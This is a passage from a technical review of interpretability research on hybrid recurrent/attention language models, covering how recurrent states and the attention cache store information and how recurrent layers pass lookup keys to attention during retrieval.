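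Individual features also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. Young trained several SAEs on the same states and found similar numbers of registers and bundles each time, but fewer than 1% of features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any feature from another run. The feature for newly introduced names is therefore a product of one SAE training run. Researchers could still use it to predict or change the model's behaviour, but they shouldn't treat it as one of the units in which the model stores information.

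In Mamba-2, Young found that replacement beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions, but registers were less similar to the real writes than in Gated DeltaNet, with a median cosine of 0.058. He attributes this to the rank of the write, saying that Gated DeltaNet writes a rank-one matrix and, incorrectly, that Mamba-2 updates a diagonal state. Jiang and colleagues, citing the Mamba-2 paper by Dao and Gu, describe Mamba-2's write as $v_t k_t^\top$, which is also a rank-one matrix. Only the decay can be written as a diagonal matrix, because it is a single number. *WriteSAE* itself lists the state of a Mamba-2 head as 128 by 64, which isn't diagonal.

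The features Young fitted to Mamba-2 were less similar, possibly because their diagonal form doesn't match Mamba-2's writes. Both layers write at rank one, so the comparison provides no evidence about write rank.

### Predicting what an edit will do

If researchers could predict how a change to the state affects the model's later output, they could choose edits deliberately. *WriteSAE* derives a formula for this. Suppose someone adds a small matrix $\varepsilon v_i w_i^\top$ to a head's state at token $t_0$. The predicted change in the score of a given word at a later token $t$ is

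$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \Big(\prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t} \alpha_s\Big)\,(w_i^\top q_t)\,(v_i^\top u)$$

where $u$ is the vector that the model uses to score that word. The first factor after $\varepsilon$ is how much of the edit survives decay. The second is how well the later query matches the edit's key, and the third is how far the edit's value favours the word.

The formula leaves out removal, which Young justifies by assuming that later keys are nearly perpendicular to $w_i$. But Jiang and colleagues found that keys concentrate in a few directions, so the assumption will fail for any edit that lies along one of them.

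The last factor has a more basic problem. The value $v_i$ has 128 numbers, while $u$ is as long as a residual-stream vector, so their product isn't defined. In the full derivation in the paper's appendix, the factor is $u^\top J v_i$, where the matrix $J$ stands for everything between the head's read-out and the final residual stream, including the normalisation, the output gate, the output projection $W_O$ and all later layers. Young then drops $J$ and absorbs its effect into the first factor, so a number that is supposed to measure decay also includes the effect of the output projection.

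According to the appendix, Young fitted that number by least squares, separately for each combination of prompt, feature and evaluated token. In the main text, Young nevertheless describes the formula as having no fitted parameters. The headline result is a median $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 means perfect prediction. With so many fitted numbers, a close match is expected and doesn't support the formula much. For words that the edit affects less, around 50th in rank, $R^2$ fell to 0.05. In Mamba-2 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model it was slightly negative, which is worse than always predicting the average.

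The paper's equations also mix the two layouts of the state. The update writes $k_t v_t^\top$, which requires reading with $S_t^\top q_t$, but the derivation uses $S_t q_t$. The formula above follows the layout used here, with $w_i$ on the key side. If the experiments followed the printed equations, they matched the query with the wrong side of the feature. Both sides have 128 dimensions, so the software would not have reported an error.

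A test without the fitted numbers gives a better idea of what the formula can do. For a chosen word, Young calculated the value direction that should raise its score most, this time with the output projection included:

$$v^* = \frac{W_O^\top u}{\lVert W_O^\top u \rVert}$$

Here $W_O$ is the part of the output projection that belongs to the head. He wrote this direction into the state at a single position and measured the change in the word's score in 2,000 trials. Predictions from the weights were right about whether the score would rise or fall in 84.6% of trials, but they were nearly useless for the size of the change, with a correlation of 0.16 and an $R^2$ of −0.06.

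#### Changing the text a model writes

Young then used these directions to make the model output particular words. He wrote the target word's direction into three consecutive states, at three times the size of a normal write, and let the model generate 20 tokens. When the unmodified model had ranked the target word between 100th and 1,000th, the word appeared in 100% of continuations, compared with 33.3% without the edit.

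This result is less general than it sounds, because each group of 300 trials combined 30 prompts, 5 positions and, by the paper's totals, only 2 target words. The unedited text is also the same whichever position Young edits, so the comparison rests on 60 pairs of prompt and word. In the three other groups, whose words were unrelated to the context, the target word never appeared at any strength, although it often rose thousands of places in the ranking. Doubling the strength of the edit made it less effective. In Mamba-2, the same procedure had no effect in 3,600 trials.

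Erasing a feature had a small but specific effect. One feature in the small Qwen model most favoured the word "space". Young deleted the write at 150 tokens where the feature was active, which typically lowered the probability of "space" by about 11%. The model had ranked this word around 68,000th, so the change would never be visible in the text. Adding the feature at tokens where it wasn't active had no clear effect.

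The best evidence that such features can change what a larger model writes comes from an experiment on layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B. Young amplified the features most active at the ends of sentences while the model generated text. He tried four strengths and chose one that reduced the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2 over 40 prompts. The reduction remains significant after correcting for the number of strengths tried. Amplifying random features at the highest strength raised the average to 19.0, so the reduction doesn't come from disturbing the state in general.

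It's unclear why features that mark the end of a sentence make line breaks rarer. A similar attempt in layer 12, with features for proper nouns, left the share of capitalised words unchanged. Those features hardly distinguished proper nouns from other words. The difference in their activity was about a tenth as large as the one at sentence boundaries in layer 9.

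## Separating the recurrent state from the attention cache

After a hybrid model reads a prompt, it keeps information from it in two stores. One is the attention layers' KV cache, and the other is the recurrent layers' states, along with the recent inputs their convolutions need. To find out which store a behaviour normally depends on, researchers erase a whole store, or swap it for one from another prompt, and let the model continue, since editing part of one state doesn't show this.

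The timing of the intervention matters a lot. The table shows three results for Qwen3.5-9B on nearly the same task, looking up a value in a short dictionary. The first is from *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), and the other two are from Zeng and colleagues.

| Intervention | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erase all recurrent states | After the dictionary, before the question | 94% correct |
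| Transplant the output of three recurrent layers from a prompt with another question | At the final token | 99% answer the other question |
| Switch off the first three recurrent layers | Throughout | 1% correct |

Erasing the states after the dictionary removes only what the recurrent layers carried over from it. The layers still build new states while the model reads the question. By the final token, the states also reflect the question, so a transplant at that point tests what the model has built up while reading it. Transplanting the layers' states instead of their output also redirects the answer. Switching off a layer removes its memory, but it also removes everything the layer does with the current token and changes the keys and values that later attention layers store.

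Someone could cite the 94% as proof that retrieval doesn't need recurrent layers, but the 1% shows that it does.

### Keeping one store and erasing the other

Afendulev and colleagues call their main method split-prefill. The model reads a context, such as a dictionary, and they save the KV cache and the recurrent states. The model then reads a question with both or with only one of them. The question is the same each time and every layer processes it normally, so the conditions differ only in what the model keeps from the context. They group the convolution histories with the recurrent states.

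In most public implementations, recurrent layers use a restored state only if they receive the next tokens one at a time. If the question arrives as a block, they start from zero without any error message, and the "states only" condition then tests a model that has received no context. Afendulev and colleagues therefore checked whether restoring the state changed the model's output scores. In one model it changed nothing until they fed in the question token by token, after which the largest change was 12.1.

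Two of their tasks require exact retrieval. In one, the model gives the value for a key in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, and in the other it names the item at a given position in a list. The remaining two tasks test how the model answers. In the first, the context contains an instruction to answer only in a certain language, followed by a question in English. In the second, the context describes a persona, such as a pirate, and another language model judges whether the answer fits it.

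| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | KV cache only | States only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | KV cache only | States only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary lookup | 100% | 89% | 0% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| List position | 100% | 98% | 0% | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Requested language | 97% | 1% | 70% | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| Persona | 69% | 14% | 49% | 71% | 6% | 28% |

The models kept 64% to 98% of their full retrieval accuracy with only the KV cache, but retrieved nothing with only the recurrent states. They failed even on very short dictionaries and lists, so the state's limited size can't explain this failure. The pattern was reversed for language and persona.

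The retrieval result also held in seven other hybrids, including Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid, where accuracy with only the states never exceeded 2%. The results for manner were less uniform. In the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Falcon-H1, the KV cache alone preserved the persona better than the states did. The 34-billion-parameter version still answered in the requested language 41% of the time with only the states and 25% of the time with only the cache. Falcon-H1's parallel design can't fully explain these results, because the 3-billion-parameter version shares it.

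The KV cache contains the language instruction, and the model can report it. When asked which language it should answer in, Qwen3.5-9B with only the cache gave the language's name in English ("French") 90% of the time and in the language itself ("Français") 5% of the time. With only the states, the figures were 10% and 95%. So with only the cache, the model could state the instruction without following it. This test had only 20 prompts per run, and Falcon-H1-34B showed the opposite pattern with only the states, giving the English name 65% of the time and the language's own name 10% of the time.

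Afendulev and colleagues caution that erasing one store puts the model in an unnatural condition, because the two stores normally develop together. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from the mismatch, even if the remaining store contains the information. Erasing the cache also removes the context's first token, which attention layers often use as a sink. Su and colleagues found that tampering with that token's activations badly damages retrieval.

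The zeros therefore don't prove that facts are missing from the states. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) substituted states from matched prompts instead of erasing anything, and found that late recurrent layers in some hybrids can look up a stored fact by its key.

### Crossing the stores of two contexts

A second method, state-swap, avoids empty stores. Afendulev and colleagues wrote pairs of contexts, each with its own language instruction and a dictionary that gave a different value for the same key. They combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent states from the other, then asked the model for the key's value.

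In Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B, at least 99% of answers gave the value from the cache's context in the language requested by the states' context. For example, if one context maps a key to "red" and asks for French, while the other maps it to "blue" and asks for German, combining the first context's cache with the second's states produces a German sentence with the value "red". The combined success rate was 87% to 89% in Falcon-H1-7B and 71% to 72% in Falcon-H1-34B. The value still came from the cache every time, and all the failures were in the language.

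This is better evidence than split-prefill, because both stores come from real contexts with the same format. It still only shows which store determines the answer when the two conflict. The states may contain the other value without affecting the answer. Afendulev and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what each store does during generation, and leave what it contains to future work with probes.

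Habits can also pass from one model to another through the recurrent states. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) converted the stores of Qwen3.5-27B so that Qwen3.8-27B could continue from them. On a reading-comprehension test, Qwen3.5 begins 32% of its answers with a space, and Qwen3.8 never does. When Qwen3.8 received an exact copy of Qwen3.5's states, it began 28% of its answers with a space. A small linear correction to the states eliminated these leading spaces.

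The evidence for a second reported inherited habit is weaker. With states transferred in the opposite direction, from Qwen3.8 to Qwen3.5, Qwen3.5 refused 6 of 100 requests for an access code hidden in the text. By itself, Qwen3.5 never refuses these requests, and Qwen3.8 refuses 2 of 100. But the refusals came with the corrected states. With exact copies, Qwen3.5 gave the code all 100 times, so copying the state can't fully explain the refusals.

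### False memories

If the states keep some information about a list but not its exact items, a model that has only the states should confuse words from the list with similar ones. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with a method from human memory research. They gave the model a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether the exact word "sleep" was in it. As controls, they also asked about words that were in the list and unrelated words that weren't. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

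| Model | States only: related, absent | States only: unrelated, absent | States only: present | KV cache only: related, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% | 29% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% | 5% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% | 60% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% | 32% |

With only the recurrent states, the two smaller Qwen models could easily tell unread words related to the list from unrelated words, but could barely tell the related words from those they had read. So the states carried the topic of the list. The contrast with the KV cache was much weaker in the larger models, and in Qwen3.5-27B both stores led to false memories equally often.

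In a second test, the model was given a list containing words like "sunflower" and "moonlight", then asked whether it had seen "sunlight". With only the recurrent states, Qwen3.5-4B answered yes for 32% of these absent compounds, compared with 18% when the list contained only the first part and 5% when it contained only the second. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts of a word but loses the link between them. "Weakens" would be more accurate than "loses", because the same model answered yes for 53% of compounds that were in the list. The effect disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B, which answered yes for 52% of absent compounds when both parts were present and for 50% or 52% when only one was.

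### When retrieval also needs the state

*DASC*, which saves memory by storing only part of each recurrent state, includes a similar test on larger models. The model reads a long text containing one hidden item. The test then erases the recurrent state, the attention cache, or both before the model reads the rest of the prompt.

| Store erased | Qwen3-Next (80B) | Kimi Linear (48B) |
|---|---|---|
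| None | 100% | 100% |
| Recurrent states | 99% | 100% |
| KV cache | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

This agrees with the split-prefill results and has the same limit. The test erases the states left by the text, but the recurrent layers still process the question. *DASC* also warns against concluding that the states are generally redundant, because this task is the easiest in its benchmark.

For harder tasks, the team erased only some of the state, starting with the parts that forget fastest. To find them, it used the decay gate's formula but replaced the part that depends on the text with one fixed number per model. This gives a decay factor $\alpha$ for each head in Qwen3-Next, and for each key channel in the two Kimi models. The retention horizon is the number of tokens until 0.1% of the old content remains:

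$$H = \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln \alpha}$$

| Model | Median $\alpha$ | Tokens to one half | Retention horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 0.969 | 22 | 219 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.942 | 12 | 116 |
| Kimi Linear | 0.471 | 1 | 9 |

The typical channel in Kimi Linear therefore loses about half its content with every token. But in 61% of the model's heads, some channels have a horizon above 16 tokens and others don't. Channels with longer horizons also tended to hold larger numbers at the end of a text, with a median rank correlation of 0.53.

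The team then erased every head or channel whose horizon was below a cutoff and kept the entire KV cache. On texts of 16,000 tokens, Kimi Linear's average over 13 long-context tasks stayed at 95% with a cutoff of 16 tokens and fell to 88% with a cutoff of 1,024. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the simple search for one hidden item, but it fell from 100% to 82% on a search with similar items as distractors and from 100% to 72% on listing the most common words. Qwen3-Next's average hardly changed, though its score on the hardest task with distractors fell from 100% to 87%. Each of these scores comes from only 30 texts, so small differences mean little.

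The KV cache was complete throughout, so the larger drops show that some retrieval evidently depends on what the recurrent layers carried over from the text, even if retrieving a single hidden item doesn't. Split-prefill also supports this, since Falcon-H1-3B fell from 100% to 64% on dictionary lookup without its recurrent states.

The team also tested whether slow decay shows which channels matter, by comparing the effect of erasing fast-forgetting channels with that of erasing random sets of the same size. In Kimi Linear, erasing the fast-forgetting channels did less damage in all 15 comparisons on reasoning benchmarks. At the 16-token cutoff, for example, the model scored 60.3% on the mathematics competition AIME with those channels erased, 56.3% with random channels erased, and 60.7% with the full state. In Qwen3-Next, the two methods did about equally well.

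### Predicting ordinary text

Most of these tasks have a short correct answer in the prompt. The states seem to matter more for predicting the next words of a book. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) transferred the stores of Qwen3.5-4B to the 9-billion-parameter model after 4,096 tokens from each of 64 books, then measured the larger model's prediction loss on the next 64 tokens.

| What the 9B model received | Loss (nats per token) |
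|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.246 |
| Translated KV cache | 3.115 |
| Translated KV cache, states and convolution histories | 2.368 |
| Its own stores, from reading the text | 2.161 |

The translated cache provided about 12% of the benefit of having read the text, and all the stores together provided 81%. Adding the states and histories helped on every book.

Villani notes that this tests the states and the convolution histories together. No condition tested the states alone, either. The cache came from another model and may work badly without its matching states, so 12% probably understates the value of a native cache. But two other handover experiments fit the result. Cai and colleagues found that correct states improved a receiving model's predictions more than a correct cache did. In Kvedaras and Rasymas's transfer to Kimi Linear, starting the recurrent layers from zero raised the KL divergence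 between the predictions after transfer and the model's normal predictions from 0.082 to 0.344.

### Removing whole components

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed all components of one type for the entire run. They tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, which alternates between layer types, and Falcon-H1-0.5B, which has both types of component in every block.

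| Model | Removed | Perplexity | MMLU | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 7.6 | 48.9% | 51.6% |
| | Recurrent layers | 268,337 | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| | Attention layers | 625 | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 5.6 | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| | Mamba-2 paths | 295 | 22.4% | 26.5% |
| | Attention paths | 17.7 | 22.8% | 36.9% |

Both models need both components. Every removal reduced MMLU accuracy to about chance (25%). But these benchmark scores provide little evidence about each type of component, because removing the same number of random layers gave similar results. Removing Qwen's 18 recurrent layers gave an average of 20.2% over five benchmarks, compared with 19.9% for 18 random layers. Removing its 6 attention layers gave 21.0%, compared with 20.6% for 6 random layers.

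Perplexity separates the conditions better, but the comparison is uneven in Qwen, which has three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers. Removing 6 random layers gave an average perplexity of 41,154, compared with 625 for removing the 6 attention layers. Borobia and colleagues suggest that removing one type of component may do less harm than removing arbitrary layers, though they warn that the variance is high. One of the five random trials produced nearly the whole effect. The layers removed in that trial included the model's first, which is recurrent, and perplexity reached 204,370. The other four trials averaged 350, which is lower than the 625 from removing attention.

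The same problem affects the comparison with a transformer. Removing 6 random layers multiplied perplexity by about 5,400 in the hybrid and 641,000 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Hybrids may tolerate layer removal better, but with so few trials and such sensitive early layers, the averages may depend mostly on which layers were drawn.

The depth of the removed paths mattered about as much as their type. Removing the Mamba-2 paths in the first third of Falcon cut its MMLU score from 56.8% to 25.5%, while removing those in the last third cut it only to 53.8%. Removing the attention paths in the same thirds cut it to 27.8% and 55.3%, respectively.

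Borobia and colleagues removed recurrence differently in Qwen and Falcon, so the larger rise in Qwen's perplexity (35,200-fold, compared with 53-fold in Falcon) doesn't show that Qwen depends on recurrence more. In Qwen, they replaced each removed layer's output with its input, which also removed the layer's feed-forward part. In Falcon, they set one path's output to zero and left the other path and the feed-forward part in place. Comparisons within Falcon are fairer because every block loses one path in either condition, and there removing the recurrent paths raised perplexity more than removing the attention paths did.

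Even in Falcon, the increase doesn't measure the value of recurrent memory alone. Removing the Mamba-2 paths also changes the KV cache, because later blocks compute their attention keys and values from a different residual stream. Running split-prefill on the same small models and text would show how much of the increase comes from losing the recurrent states.

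## How recurrent layers take part in retrieval

Experiments that erase or swap whole stores suggest that a hybrid model takes the facts it repeats from the attention cache. But Qwen3.5-9B fails an easy dictionary lookup when researchers switch off its first three recurrent layers. Two studies from autumn 2026 help explain this by testing what the recurrent layers do during a lookup.

### The case for attention

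*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) gives the most detailed earlier account. Bick and colleagues found that models retrieve in two steps. First, a gather head summarizes a short stretch of text, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, at its last token. Then, at the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer compares these summaries and takes information from the one that fits. In a pruned version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B with one head of each kind in its last two layers, removing either head cut the MMLU score from 66% to about 25%, which is chance.

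Purely recurrent models learn the same two steps, but their implicit attention is more blurred, and they need more heads to carry out the steps. In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from passing anything to the last token. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the average on tests that don't require choosing a letter stayed at 70%. The intact recurrent layers did not make up for the loss.

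In a follow-up, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) turned a 1-billion-parameter transformer into a hybrid that kept only 10 attention heads, 2% of the total. The hybrid recovered over 95% of the original's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. They could then shrink the recurrent state eightfold with limited loss, so part of a large state may only be compensating for missing attention.

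In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in three hybrid models while the models generated their answers. None could then find a sentence hidden in a text of up to 4,096 tokens, even when given the text and the question twice. Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends "exclusively on self-attention layers".

"Exclusively" is too strong, because they never switched off a recurrent layer. If a lookup needs a recurrent layer and an attention layer in sequence, removing the attention layer also gives 0%. Two of their three models were versions of RecurrentGemma. As Kale and colleagues point out, its recurrent layers keep a vector instead of a matrix of keys and values, so a query cannot look up a value by key.

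Other evidence also suggests that recurrent layers are poor at retrieval. Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, trained small hybrids with their layers in different orders and found that attention contributed most to associative recall in all of them. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) reports that Mamba can fail to pick out the right information even when its state size is not the limit. But a layer that retrieves badly by itself could still help another layer retrieve.

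### The block that sets the query

Zeng and colleagues looked for such help in a simple task. Each prompt contains eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and a question about the value of one key. It ends with the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", and a marker that opens bold type, so the next word should be "wood". They wrote 100 prompts in each of three formats and counted an answer as correct only if the model ranked the value above every other word in its vocabulary.

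To find where the lookup happens in Qwen3.5-9B, they cut the model off after each layer in turn and had the shortened model choose among the eight values. It did no better than chance until they kept layer 19 (counting from zero), an attention layer they call the reader. Keeping that layer restored 67% of the full model's advantage over chance. Scores on knowledge tests instead rose gradually with depth. The first 24 of the 32 layers gave 94% of the full model's advantage on retrieval but only 47% on knowledge.

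Zeng and colleagues tested each of the model's eight blocks of three recurrent layers in two ways. In a removal, they set the output of the block's recurrent layers to zero at every token. In a transplant, they copied the block's output at the final token between two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They left the feed-forward layers in place in both tests.

Removing the block just before the reader, layers 16 to 18, left accuracy at 100%, even though the reader's attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Transplanting the block's output at the final token, however, made the model answer the other prompt's question in 99% of pairs and moved the reader's attention to the other entry. Transplanting any other block's output did not have this effect, and neither did copying this block's output at the dictionary's tokens. Zeng and colleagues call layers 16 to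 18 the Address block.

Attention matches a query against keys, so the Address block could have changed either one. They recomputed the reader's attention twice, first with only the query taken from a run without the Address block, then with only the keys taken from that run. Selectivity, the logarithm of the attention on the right entry minus the average logarithm for the other entries, was 5.45 in the normal run, 1.36 with the altered query and 4.80 with the altered keys. If these are natural logarithms, the right entry received about 230 times the typical attention on another entry in the normal run, but only about 4 times with the altered query. The Address block therefore affects the reader's attention mainly through the query.

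#### State and current input

The block could get this information from the token it is processing or from its recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the states of the block's three layers from one run into the other, and let the receiving run process its own final token. This redirected 99% of answers. Copying the block's input at the final token, but not its states, redirected none, and neither did copying the states of the model's first block or of the block just before the Address block.

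An analysis of the block's current input would therefore miss the part that redirects the answer.

The word "mango" comes two tokens before the final marker, so it is within the window of a four-token convolution. Zeng and colleagues describe copying only the recurrent states, but their software needs checking to confirm that it left the convolution histories in place. If it did, the receiving prompt's own key was still in the window and the transplanted state overrode it, which makes the result stronger. If the software copied the histories too, some of the effect may have come through the convolution.

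This task also requires little of the state, which only has to carry the key from the question across a few tokens, because the start of the answer has just repeated it. The state doesn't need to store the dictionary, because the reader gets the value from the cache.

### What the first block contributes

Removing the model's first block cut accuracy to 1%, and removing its first layer alone cut it to 5%. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in small hybrids, where removing only the first block reduced recall by up to 90%. Each block in those hybrids contains both Mamba and attention, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

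In Qwen3.5-9B, the lookup depends on the first block but not on its memory. Zeng and colleagues replaced the whole block with a linear map applied to each token separately, which can't move information between tokens.

| First block | Retrieval accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 10.6 |
| Replaced by a linear map | 100% | 44.7 |
| Recurrent output set to zero | 0% | 1,059 |
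| Removed entirely | 0% | about 60,000 |

Retrieval was perfect with the linear map, so removing the block must break retrieval because later layers then receive token vectors in a form they can't use. The higher perplexity shows that the block does more than this for ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues call it the Encode block, and the whole mechanism the Encode–Address circuit.

The 1% accuracy therefore shows that the lookup depends on what these layers do to each token, but it isn't evidence that the lookup depends on their recurrence. The evidence for that comes from the Address block.

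### Exchanging blocks between Qwen3.5 and Granite

Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H have different update rules, but Zeng and colleagues found that one model could use the other's Address block. They fitted linear maps to convert between the two models' internal vectors and did not change either model's weights.

In one test, they copied the Address block's output at the final token from one model into the other, which was answering a different question about the same dictionary. In a second test, they replaced the receiving model's Address block with the other model's, which then processed the prompt itself.

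| From → to | Answers redirected by copied output | Accuracy with block removed | Accuracy with new block, recurrent output zeroed | Accuracy with new block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 1B | 98% | 1% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite 1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 91% | 30% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 7B | 99% | 0% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite 7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 83% | 35% | 21% | 46% |

The accuracies in the last row come from a version of Qwen3.5-9B cut off after the reader, so that later attention layers couldn't recover the answer. This version scored 75% with its own block.

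The zeroed control keeps the linear maps and the new block's feed-forward layers, so the higher scores in the last column must come from the recurrent layers. Granite 7B splits retrieval between two blocks with an attention layer between them. Within that model, transplanting only the earlier block changed 3% to 6% of answers, while transplanting both changed 90% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues left out the attention layer when they moved the blocks to Qwen, which probably explains the weak result in the last row.

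The exchange shows that two different update rules can do the same job, but the job may be so simple that any block that brings the key's identity to the final token would be enough. Inserting a different recurrent block from the same donor model would test whether other blocks work as well as the Address block.

### Why removal can leave the answer unchanged

The contrast between removal and transplant varies across the Qwen3.5 family. For the two model sizes that can be checked against separate results, the figures below match averages over the three prompt formats.

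| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B (mixture of experts) | 3 | 34% | 75% |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the results for the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models to redundancy. Recurrent blocks after the Address block also carry a weak signal about which key appears in the question. The Address block's stronger signal overrides the weak one when the block is present, but without it, the weak signal is enough for later attention layers to find the entry.

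Removing a block and transplanting its output can give different results without contradiction, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose the Address block adds 10 points to the key in the question and a later block adds 2. If the Address block is removed, the right key still leads 2 to 0 and the answer doesn't change. If its output is instead replaced with one from a question about another key, that other key leads 10 to 2 and the answer changes. Removal tests whether the rest of the model can produce the answer without the block, while a transplant tests whether the block's signal outweighs the rest of the model's when they conflict.

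A model's confidence can also change greatly while its accuracy stays the same. Zeng and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the right value and one alternative, before the model converts scores into probabilities. When they removed the Address block from the 9-billion-parameter model, it still answered correctly, but the gap fell from 23.8 to 11.6. The odds favoring the right value over the alternative therefore fell from about 20 billion to one to about 100,000 to one.

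In the smaller models, one Address block can direct all the readers because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, each Address block directs its own readers, so researchers have to transplant several blocks together to redirect the answer. A researcher who tested blocks one at a time in the 27-billion-parameter model would see no change in the answer and might wrongly conclude that recurrent layers play no part in retrieval.

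Size alone doesn't determine how much redundancy a model has. The 35-billion-parameter model scored 34% after removal, well below the 4-billion-parameter one. The larger model is the only mixture-of-experts model of the six, but it's impossible to tell from one example whether this is the reason.

### A key the model has to work out

In the dictionary task, the key is in the question. Kale and colleagues studied questions where the model has to find the key first. For example, in a story where the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the question is "Where is the ball?" The model needs "Alice" to find the answer, but her name isn't in the question.

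They wanted to know what the model's internal vector at the final token contains just before it answers. It could hold the key (Alice), the answer itself (garden) or a pointer to the line of the prompt with the relevant fact. To separate these, they copied the vector from one story into another, where each possibility would favour a different place:

| If the copied vector carries | It should favour |
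|---|---|
| the first story's answer | office, where Alice is in the first story |
| the key "Alice" | garden, where Alice is in the second story |
| the position of the fact | kitchen, on the same line of the second story |
| none of these | no place in particular; hall serves as the baseline |

For each place, they measured $\Delta$, the change that the copied vector made to that place's score, and subtracted the change for the baseline:

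$$\text{key effect} = \Delta(\text{garden}) - \Delta(\text{hall}), \qquad \text{position effect} = \Delta(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta(\text{hall})$$

They calculated the effect of a carried answer the same way, using "office" instead of "garden". Subtracting the baseline removes changes that affect all the places equally. Each story contained 17 facts, and most measurements used 200 sets of stories. Most of the layer-by-layer work used arbitrary codes and numbers instead of the names and places.

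They repeated the transplant at the input of every layer in twelve models: five hybrids that alternate layer types, two parallel hybrids and five transformers. In each model, the key effect peaked at the input of one layer, which contained attention. Across that layer, the key effect fell and the answer effect rose. Most of the conversion of "Alice" into "garden" therefore happens in that layer.

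In Nemotron-H-8B, a hybrid with 4 attention layers and 24 Mamba-2 layers, the switch happened at layer 40, its last attention layer. Just before that layer, the key effect was 1.13 and the position effect was 0.36, so copying the vector multiplied the odds of "garden" against "hall" by about 3.1 and those of "kitchen" against "hall" by about 1.4. The vector therefore mainly carried the key, along with weaker information about the fact's position. Attention layers accounted for 95% of the total rise in the answer effect in this model, and for at least 88% in every hybrid that alternates layer types.

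Kale and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the key from the same vectors. In Nemotron-H, the key first became readable at layer 29, well before the key effect peaked. After the attention layer had used the key, probes could still identify it in 62% to 86% of cases across the twelve models, compared with 33% by chance. In three hybrids, though, copying the vector at that point no longer made the model look up Alice's place at all, so a probe can find a key that the remaining layers no longer use.

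#### Recurrent layers pass the key to attention

Kale and colleagues tested what recurrent layers add by preparing two source stories with the same answer but different keys, Alice in one and Bob in the other. They copied the outputs of selected recurrent layers at the final token of Bob's story into the run on Alice's story, just before the attention layer that finds the answer. They then transplanted the resulting vector into the test story as before. If these outputs carry the key, the lookup of Alice's place should weaken and the lookup of Bob's should appear.

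| Model | Layers exchanged | Alice's lookup remaining | Bob's lookup created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 3 selected | 10% | 31% |
| | 3 for comparison | 72% | 26% |
| Granite 4.0-H micro | 3 selected | 8% | 17% |
| | 3 for comparison | 99% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 selected | 30% | 51% |
| | 4 for comparison | 100% | 2% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1 selected | 70% | 39% |
| | 1 for comparison | 98% | 0% |

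They selected the layers that had raised the key effect most in a separate measurement and compared them with layers that had hardly raised it. Exchanging the selected layers weakened Alice's lookup in all four models. The evidence that the selected layers also supply Bob's key is weaker, especially in Nemotron-H, where exchanging the comparison layers had almost as much effect. Some estimates are also imprecise, such as the 10% for Nemotron-H, which has a margin of 20 percentage points either way.

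In Granite, nearly all the effect came from a single recurrent layer. In Nemotron-H, it was spread over three, and none of them came close to the combined effect alone. Kale and colleagues call this process a handoff, because recurrent layers supply the key and an attention layer uses it. In Nemotron-H, eight of the 32 attention heads in layer 40 reproduced practically the whole key effect by themselves, and freezing all 32 at their normal outputs eliminated it.

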